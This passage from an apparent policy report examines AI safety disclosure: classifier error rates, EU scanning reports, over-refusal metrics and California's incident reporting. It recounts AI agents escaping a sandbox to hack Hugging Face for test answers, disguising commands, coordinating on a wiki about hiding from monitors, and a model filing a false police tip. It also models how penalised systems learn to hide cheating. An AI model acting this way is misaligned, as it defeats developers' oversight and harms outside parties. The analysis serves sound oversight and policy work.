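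Disclosure is poorer among open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost every model had a card, and 75.2% had information specifically about safety. But many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe how the developer had tested it. A model's popularity was not meaningfully related to the depth of its documentation, so users appear to put little pressure on developers to disclose more. Most of these models probably fall below the computing threshold in SB 53.

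### What company rankings measure

Some readers rely on rankings because companies' figures are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, chose their own weights and assigned grades, which the institute averaged. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

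The index measures several things that matter for recall figures, including whether outsiders tested a model before its release and whether independent reviewers examined the company's evaluations. But none of its 37 indicators measures the share of dangerous requests that a company's safeguards catch, so Anthropic's first place doesn't mean that its classifiers miss the smallest share.

The ranking also depends partly on how much companies disclose. The reviewers worked from public documents, such as model cards, and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its relatively strong transparency. A company with excellent safeguards but a sparse model card could therefore rank below one with mediocre safeguards and a detailed card, although rewarding disclosure is reasonable because it encourages companies to publish more. The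 institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades predate both the new Fable 5 classifier and GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether publishing recall helps attackers

Companies have a serious reason not to publish everything about their classifiers. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. If a company revealed that its classifier caught 95% of requests about one class of weapon and 60% about another, attackers would know to concentrate on the second. Regular updates could also show them whether the company had fixed a weakness they were using. Publishing the test prompts would be worse, because attackers could practise on them.

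A single overall recall figure is much less dangerous. An attacker who learns that recall is 67% still doesn't know which messages get through, and could learn more by sending a few dozen and seeing which ones the system blocks. The figure might persuade someone to choose one company's model over another's, but an online rumour could do the same. Most estimates also have a wide margin of error, which makes them even less useful to attackers.

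Companies also publish such figures when they are good. OpenAI gives refusal rates above 97% for biology jailbreaks, with their ranges, and Anthropic announced that it blocked one technique more than 99% of the time. If a high figure is safe to publish, it is hard to argue that a lower one for the same kind of test must be secret. Attackers would soon learn to treat a missing figure as a sign of weakness, while ordinary readers might not notice the omission. Secrecy is easier to justify for recent weaknesses that the company hasn't yet fixed, and for results by narrow category.

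A company could publish its classifier's overall recall with a margin of error, the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and a general description of the test, and show the test's details only to a regulator or auditor. OpenAI already shares some sensitive material this way. It has given selected outside experts the weapons scenarios it uses to test its safeguards.

SB 53 also allows developers to redact published documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules cover only redactions, so a developer that never put its classifier's recall in the document doesn't have to explain the omission or keep a record of the figure.

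## False-positive rates in the EU's reports on child-abuse scanning

Since 2021, an EU law has required companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse material to report how often their classifiers are wrong. None of the American state laws covered so far requires this. The error rates companies reported under the EU law for the first four years can't be compared, because each company chose its own way to calculate them.

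EU privacy rules began to cover webmail and messaging apps in December 2020, which left companies without a legal basis for scanning them. Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception. To use it, companies had to publish a yearly report on how much they scanned, what they found, how many users complained, and the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives) of the different technologies used". The exception covered only technologies that kept errors as low as possible, so reporting a high error rate could cast doubt on whether a company's scanning was legal.

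The exception was originally due to end in August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026. A week before that date, Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it for another two years (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exception lapsed. In July, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restored it until April 2028. The new law keeps the reporting duty and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators working on a permanent law were due to meet again on 8 December, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

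### What the companies submitted

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists the error rates that five companies submitted for 2023 and 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that reviewers rejected ÷ all flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action ÷ all flags |
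| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after appeal ÷ items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed ÷ appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Said it had too little data |

LinkedIn calculated its 0%, apparently the best record, by dividing zero reversals by zero appeals, which doesn't give a rate. LinkedIn's rate for 2021 was also 0%, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), although its reviewers had confirmed only 31 of 75 suspected files. If software flagged all 75, LinkedIn's error rate by Google's method would have been 59%.

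Google and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, calculated their false-positive rates the same way but for different tasks. Google's figure covers only hash matching of known images, although Google also uses classifiers to find new ones. Yubo's covers only new images and grooming, where the software has to classify material that nobody has labelled before. Yubo's higher rate therefore doesn't show that its software is worse than Google's.

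Yubo also describes its 13% error rate as 87% "accuracy", meaning precision, the share of flags that were correct. The Commission cites this figure alongside research in which software detected grooming with 92% accuracy. The 92% is the share of all conversations that the software classified correctly, so the two percentages can't be compared either.

### One set of flags, five error rates

Suppose a company scans a billion harmless messages and a much smaller number of abusive ones. Its software flags 100,000 messages, of which 20,000 are harmless. Users appeal 1,000 of the flags, and the company reverses 500.

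| Method | Calculation | "Error rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Reviewers' rejections as a share of flags, if they check every flag | 20,000 ÷ 100,000 | 20% |
| Reviewers' rejections as a share of flags, if they check one flag in ten | 2,000 ÷ 100,000 | 2% |
| Successful appeals as a share of flags | 500 ÷ 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Wrong flags as a share of harmless messages scanned | 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 | 0.002% |

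Only the last row is the false-positive rate as statisticians define it. Calculating it requires the number of harmless messages scanned, but only LinkedIn and Microsoft disclosed how much they scanned. The 20% is the share of flags that were wrong (100% minus precision), and it is the most useful figure for estimating how many innocent people's messages a moderator will read.

The 0.5% rate leaves out 19,500 of the 20,000 mistakes because nobody successfully appealed them. A user may never learn that software flagged a photo, or may open a new account to avoid discussing child abuse with strangers. Successful appeals may not all be due to software errors either, and companies didn't tell the Commission why they had restored content. The Commission acknowledged in 2023 that rates based on appeals don't necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives.

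Meta's figures show how much a rate based on appeals can change for reasons unrelated to the software.

| Meta | Items acted on | Appealed | Restored | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Restored ÷ acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.6 million | 29,000 | 3,700 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| 2023 | 3.6 million | 254,500 | 11,600 | 7.1% | 4.6% | 0.32% |
| 2024 | 1.5 million | 76,900 | 1,800 | 5.1% | 2.3% | 0.12% |

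Meta's error rate rose nearly sixfold from 2022 to 2023 because users appealed a far larger share of its decisions. The Commission doesn't explain why they did. The share of appeals that succeeded fell by almost two-thirds, so the higher error rate doesn't show that Meta's software became much less accurate. A company could raise or lower its error rate by making its appeal form easier or harder to find.

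### Rates from the software's suppliers

The Commission also cites two much lower rates that come from the makers of scanning software rather than the companies that use it. One is for PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash-matching tool. Hany Farid, who developed it, testified to the US Congress in 2019 that its estimated false-positive rate is no more than 1 in 50 billion.

Google's reviewers rejected 10 of its 1,834 hash matches in 2024, or about 1 in 183. If its tools made false matches at the rate Farid gave, Google would have had to scan about 500 billion files to get 10. More likely, most of the 10 were correct matches with images that should not have been on the list. The Commission's 2023 report suggests this can happen because companies have no common list of images confirmed as illegal in the EU and because American and European law define the material differently. Farid's estimate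 covers errors in matching but not errors in the list. It also doesn't apply when a company loosens the matching, as Amazon did before it retracted 99.6% of its reports.

The other rate comes from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes a classifier for finding new abuse images. Both Commission reports say Thorn can set the classifier to 99% precision, "meaning" a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The second figure doesn't follow from the first, and both can be true only if at least 9% of the files scanned show abuse.

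Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 of them, or 0.00027%, as abuse material. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 9.6 million items, or about 370 for each one Microsoft identified. Its precision would have been below 1% because abuse material was so rare, which is also why precision fell to 8% in the example of 10 million conversations.

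### The official formula

In November 2024 the European Commission finally issued a standard form in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916*. It defines the error rate as the share of flags that reviewers reject, and requires separate rates for known images, new images and grooming.

This formula counts every unreviewed flag as correct. In the example above, a company whose reviewers checked one flag in ten would report 2%, although 20% of its flags were wrong. It could lower its official error rate by reviewing less. The form also includes the number of flags that reviewers checked, so a reader can recover the 20% by dividing the 2,000 rejections by the 10,000 checks, provided that the company chose which flags to check at random.

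On the form, companies also report how many images and videos they scanned. Since nearly all of them are harmless, a reader could use that number to estimate the statistical false-positive rate. Readers can't do this for grooming, because companies report scanned text in bytes but errors by user account.

None of the five companies used the form for 2024. They argued that it arrived too late in the reporting period, but the Commission concluded that they had failed to comply. Their complaint has some merit, because a company that hadn't counted errors separately for each technology during the year couldn't easily reconstruct those counts in December. The 2026 law gave the Commission three months to set a new standard form, and the first reports under that law are due in early 2027.

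### Whether the scanning was proportionate

The regulation required the Commission to assess whether the benefits of scanning justified the intrusion on privacy. In both reports, the Commission found the data insufficient for a definitive answer but concluded that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It considered a minimum number of rescued children an inappropriate test of whether scanning was justified, given the harm abuse does to each child.

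Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who has long campaigned against the scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance in *Chat control evaluation report*. He argues that legislators who restrict a fundamental right must show that the restriction is necessary, and can't rely on a lack of evidence against it. His logic is right, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on privacy to be necessary and proportionate. Missing data should therefore count against the people who want the limit.

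As positive evidence, the Commission reported that authorities had identified thousands of children and that companies had removed millions of images and videos. But of the 22,473 children in its total for 2024, 19,344 were in Germany, whose figures include cases with no connection to the internet. Austria's figures are more informative because they count only children identified from reports by NCMEC, the American clearinghouse. Austria identified 25 such children over three years, during which it received about 44,000 reports of all kinds.

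A civil-liberties group could describe this as one child found for every 1,800 reports. A child-protection group could answer that the scanning helped to find 25 children. It could add that many of the other reports may concern known images of victims in other countries, whom the Austrian police could not be expected to find. Removing those images also spares victims further harm, a benefit the statistics don't fully measure.

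The two sides can also read Yubo's error rate differently. Breyer emphasises the 13–20% of flags that were wrong, and warns that moderators read the private messages of thousands of innocent users. If all the accounts that Yubo acted against for grooming were first flagged by software, its rates imply about 2,250 wrong flags in two years, so "thousands" is about right. But a defender of scanning could point out that 87% of flags in 2024 were correct, and that moderators stopped the wrong ones from going any further. The law requires a person to confirm suspected grooming before the company reports it.

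Breyer also cites an "actual error rate" of 50–75%, which he attributes to the German police and a former EU commissioner, but he doesn't explain how they calculated it. If this is the share of reports that police didn't consider criminal, it isn't comparable with Yubo's rate. Police may decide that a report shows no crime under national law even when the software correctly matched an image, and they may drop a report of a real crime because it contains too little information.

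A lower error rate would not settle the dispute, because the software scans everyone's messages even when it flags none of them. In February 2026, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) said it wanted to avoid a gap in the law but called for safeguards against general and indiscriminate scanning. When the exception was about to lapse, the Finnish group Protect Children accused the EU of turning its back on millions of victims.

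Child-protection groups also have reason to be dissatisfied with the reports, because the regulation did not require companies to report how much abuse their software missed. Google told the Commission that it monitors recall, but the Commission's reports give no recall figure for any company. A fall in Google's error rate from 1.14% to 0.54% could therefore mean that its detection improved or that the company flagged material more cautiously and missed more abuse.

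### Accuracy indicators under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their tools, not only false-positive rates. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal a classifier that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

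An "error" under Article 15 can be either a harmful post the software missed or a harmless one it removed, and the article doesn't define accuracy or the rate of error. A platform could report the share of all posts its software classified correctly, which is uninformative when harm is rare. It could also report the share of automated removals it reversed on appeal, which has the same weaknesses as Meta's figures for message scanning. Regulation 2021/1232 required something narrower and more precise, and companies still submitted rates that nobody could compare.

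### Harmless requests that AI systems refuse

AI companies publish a similar figure for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model or its classifiers refuse. This figure depends heavily on which requests the company tests. In SecureBio's biology test, the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of harmless requests, whereas Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. These rates can't be compared directly, because SecureBio asked only about biology and most real users ask about other things.

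Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 5% of harmless questions about viruses and 0.01% of all other harmless questions. If 0.5% of harmless questions are about viruses, its overall false-positive rate is

0.005 × 5% + 0.995 × 0.01% = about 0.035%.

The company could truthfully report a rate of 0.035%, even though the system would refuse 5% of a virologist's questions. The overall rate is useful for estimating the total number of wrong refusals, and the 5% rate for judging whether scientists can do their work.

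Some researchers write harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, a public set that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 of them, including a question about how to "kill" (meaning stop) a Python program. Such prompts are good at exposing classifiers that react to single words. But a company could train its classifier on the published prompts and score much better, while users with other innocent questions saw little change.

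The company also decides which prompts count as harmless. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless prompts, including 50 borderline ones about growing bacteria. The classifier flags 40 of the borderline prompts and 10 of the other 950, so its false-positive rate is 5%. If the company removes the borderline prompts because experts disagree about them, the rate falls to about 1%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

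Even with a well-chosen set of prompts, a company can lower its false-positive rate as far as it likes by raising the threshold at which the classifier flags a message. The table shows one classifier at four thresholds, tested on 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless prompts.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 97% | 5,000 | 5% |
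| Medium | 900 | 90% | 1,000 | 1% |
| High | 600 | 60% | 50 | 0.05% |
| So high that it flags nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A company could truthfully advertise that this classifier has 97% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, even though no single threshold achieves both. At the low threshold, which gives 97% recall, the classifier refuses 5% of harmless prompts, 100 times the advertised rate. At the high threshold, which gives the 0.05% false-positive rate, it misses 40% of harmful prompts.

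A company can measure recall on known attacks and false positives on ordinary traffic, as long as it uses the same classifier version and threshold for both. That threshold should also be the one used in the product, since a company could otherwise publish both rates for a threshold it never applies to its users.

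## Incident tallies under California's frontier AI law

SB 53 sets the threshold at which an AI failure becomes a critical safety incident, whereas companies choose the score at which their classifiers flag a message. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which must produce a yearly summary from 1 January 2027. AI agents broke into one company's systems, took over a German website and sent a false tip to the police during the months the first summary should cover, but the summary will probably include none of these events.

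### The four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
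- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier draft was broader, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* traces the words "death or bodily injury" to late amendments. The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened the duty to report hacking, whereas New York's bill at the time covered incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm. New York has since adopted the narrower wording, so all three states' tallies will leave out the same events.

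SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that damages property but injures no one. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

Under the statute, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so a developer that discovers an incident eight months late can still report it on time. A committee summary from the California State Assembly instead gives the deadline as 15 days after the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

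The report has to contain only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

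The yearly summary will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the law covers few developers, readers could often guess which company a described incident involved, and the office may decide to publish little more than the number of incidents.

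### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and ran the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents (copies of the models working on their own) got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

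Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the staff who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this activity was.

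*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The break-in injured no one and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception category could apply. An event falls into that category only if it meets three requirements.

**Deception of the developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena say this may count as deception, but that the models may simply have used every means available. When they wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts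 it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A failed attempt may still qualify, because the statute covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, and that wording arguably describes a purpose.

The exemption in California's frontier AI law covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably falls outside the exemption. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exemption more broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

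Arnold and Llerena find that a material increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to satisfy. The break-in did limited financial harm and was far from an event that kills dozens of people. It showed that the models could hack on their own, but most improvements in AI models also raise the potential for harm. There is also a reasonable argument that the break-in met the requirement, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in involved both. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

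The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their detailed findings, including the evidence about disguised commands.

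Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition is circular. Often only an investigation can establish whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous. But companies have to report only events that meet those conditions, and without a report the state may have no reason to investigate.

### The wiki and the police tip

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit, to share tips on cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

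Researchers led by the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The researchers saw that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, which suggests that staff discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

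Anthropic disclosed a different set of failures on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

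| Event | Who found it | Delay | In California's tally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Eight weeks from OpenAI's first warning signs to its disclosure | No, according to the state |
| Wiki incident | Outside researchers | About four months from the first edits to publication | Almost certainly not |
| False police tip | Anthropic | About two months to detect and report | Almost certainly not |

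Neither the wiki incident nor the police tip injured anyone. The wiki incident is closer to the deception category because the agents discussed how to hide from the people monitoring them, but it would be hard to show that posts on a dormant website demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip falls outside that category because it was aimed at the police, and the law covers only deception of the developer.

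OpenAI did send a report about the wiki to the European Commission, which confirmed this in September but would not say when it received the report. The European reporting duty may not clearly have applied either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. Even so, the event may appear in a European count but not in California's.

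### How failures stay out of the count

Because the harm threshold excludes near misses, whether a safeguard failure is included in the tally depends partly on luck. If OpenAI's agents had instead broken into a hospital's systems and a patient had died, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, even though its safeguards would have failed in the same way.

The company also decides whether to classify a model's misbehaviour as an incident or a research finding. AI companies often publish research on how their models misbehave, usually describing a general tendency rather than an event with a date and a victim. OpenAI described the wiki incident as an instance of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended), similar to others it had already disclosed. It also conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just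 misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. When OpenAI published six new cases later that month, it called them reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) called the same cases "safety incidents", a label OpenAI had avoided.

SB 53 does not define where one incident ends and the next begins, so even a company that reports everything has to decide this for itself. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within days of the wiki story, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. A company could report all of this as one incident, because in every case agents were using unauthorised channels to cheat on tests. It could also count each affected outside organisation separately and report at least 14 incidents.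 A company that switched from counting organisations to counting causes could report a fall of more than 90% in a year when nothing had improved.

Finally, companies cannot report failures they have not noticed. OpenAI has a system that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the July evaluations. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes. Other developers may have had no escapes, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

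METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to search a company's training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder. Investigators could then estimate how often a failure happens, even if only one case was known before.

### What a total of zero would mean

The first summary would be almost as likely to report no critical safety incidents if the industry were dangerous as if it were safe. A total of zero would therefore be weak evidence of safety, though some readers would take it as good news.

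Suppose a careful industry has 20 escapes a year, a careless one has 200, and each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. If companies report only escapes that cause injury, the chance of a zero total is

careful industry: 0.999²⁰ = 98%

careless industry: 0.999²⁰⁰ = 82%.

If a reader initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, seeing a zero would raise their probability for the careful industry to only about 54%. A count of all escapes would be far more informative if both industries looked for them equally hard. If the careful industry looked harder, surveillance bias could make it appear worse.

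A tally could also be zero because companies are not complying with the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even a company that wanted to comply might reasonably decide it had nothing to report, given how the state interpreted the Hugging Face case.

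In later years, the total could omit incidents that companies report elsewhere. SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule does not require a report to California. If Congress created such a rule and developers chose to follow it, the state's count could fall to zero while the number of incidents rose.

The attorney general must publish a separate anonymised summary of whistleblower reports, also starting in January 2027. If the summary showed a dozen reports from employees in a year when companies reported no incidents, legislators would have a good reason to ask what the employees had seen.

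### When fewer detections mean better hiding

Companies could avoid some of these problems by counting every case of misbehaviour their monitors detect. But that count may fall because the models have learned to avoid detection. Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, uses a mathematical model to analyse this possibility.

In Hochberg's model, an AI system learns by trial and error and earns a reward of 1 for each task it appears to complete. Some tasks are impossible, so the system can earn the reward for them only by cheating. The developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Cheating takes effort *k*, and hiding it takes additional effort *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and hidden cheating with a lower probability, *d*ₖ.

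The example below uses *d*ₒ = 0.9, *d*ₖ = 0.2 and costs of 0.05 each.

| On an impossible task, the system | Average payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* | 0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k* | 0.70 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |

Hiding pays better than cheating openly when

*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*,

that is, when it lowers the chance of detection by more than it costs. Hidden cheating then replaces open cheating unless it pays less than giving up, which requires

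*d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*.

In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to stop it, but it catches only 20%.

Suppose the system attempts 1,000 impossible tasks and cheats on all of them. Before the penalty, it cheats openly, and the monitor flags 900 cases. After enough training with the penalty, it hides its cheating, and the monitor flags 200. The company could report a 78% fall in detected misbehaviour, even though the system still cheats on every task.

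The penalty works as intended on tasks the system is confident it can solve, because honest work yields the most reward there, but the problem extends to tasks it is unsure about. If honest work reduces the reward by 0.2 in the example, the system will cheat and hide it whenever it estimates more than a 12.5% chance that a task is impossible.

These results hold only if the probabilities of detection stay fixed, the monitor never flags honest work, and the effort of cheating and hiding affects what the system learns. Hidden cheating must also occur occasionally at first, because training can only reinforce behavior that occurs. If it is very rare, the penalty may appear to work for a long time.

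Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one that the developer never uses in training. If the independent monitor caught 60% of hidden cheating, it would flag 600 cases in the example while the training monitor flagged 200. If the cheating had stopped, neither would flag any. The comparison fails if hidden cheating evades both monitors equally, and a difference in their false-positive rates could create a gap in their counts even without cheating.

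The model has some experimental support. Hochberg cites a study in which researchers penalised an AI system whenever a second system, reading its reasoning, caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the first system still cheated but stopped revealing its intention. Hochberg's own reanalysis of 266 published training runs is more reassuring. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced programs that did much better on visible tests than on the full set, a possible sign of cheating. With the strongest penalty, 13 of 90 did. Hochberg acknowledges that the data don't show penalties increasing concealment, and that nobody has tested whether the model's conditions apply to the training of large language models.

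There is also no evidence that such training caused the Hugging Face break-in, though impossible tasks were clearly important in it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. In Hochberg's model, such a reward can displace hidden cheating if it is large enough and the developer checks some of the claims. Removing whatever flaw lets cheating earn a reward also works, because hiding the cheating then has no advantage.

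Because of this risk, OpenAI does not withdraw rewards from training samples that its misalignment monitors flag. A law requiring companies to publish the number of flags could weaken that restraint, since training against the monitor is a quick way to lower the number. Hochberg wants companies to report each fix along with the incident, including whether the fix penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed that it worked.

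### Proposals to widen reporting

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules for tracking and disclosing such behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports covering the previous six months. On 20 September, an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside service. OpenAI published a report on the incident on 25 September and paused training of its most capable models. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

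The framework is voluntary, however, so OpenAI can change it or decide that a case falls outside it. OpenAI also set the terms when it invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that expanding the existing laws would be a more durable solution.

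OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. The wider incident reporting that the governor's office recommended in November would probably need new legislation, because SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services revise the definition of an incident. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, but only of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

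*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers a way to compare the options. It examines nine case studies using seven features of a reporting system: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, how the authorities enforce it, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. It defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which would include all three of the 2026 cases. Lawmakers could change SB 53's harm requirement without changing the rest of the system, but the reports would still contain very little detail.

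Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control over it would count even if nobody was hurt. They would also let regulators refine the categories and investigate, because a short statement would not show how hard it was for a model to escape or whether the company had ignored earlier signs.

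### The case for a narrow threshold

Defenders of the current law can reasonably argue that a broader duty would cost more, overwhelm the state and make companies afraid to look for problems.

A short report takes little effort to file, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to file one can therefore cover many more events. The argument weakens if companies must also answer the detailed questions that the two want regulators to ask. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem, with periodic reports for less urgent events.

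A more serious concern is that there would be too many reports to handle. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt could produce thousands of trivial reports. Large numbers of unchecked reports made through the child-abuse clearinghouse have already wasted investigators' time. California could limit the duty to cases where a model affected systems outside its test environment, and ask for one report per cause with a count of the organisations affected. This would cover all three of the 2026 cases without requiring a report each time a model cheated on a programming exercise.

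Fear of liability may be the hardest problem to solve. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A company could respond by searching its logs less thoroughly, which would lower its incident count and leave it with less to disclose.

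SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. Full immunity would go too far, because a negligent company could escape penalties by reporting its own failures. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of monitoring, so that a company could not avoid reporting failures by not looking for them.

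## Crash and disengagement reports by self-driving car companies

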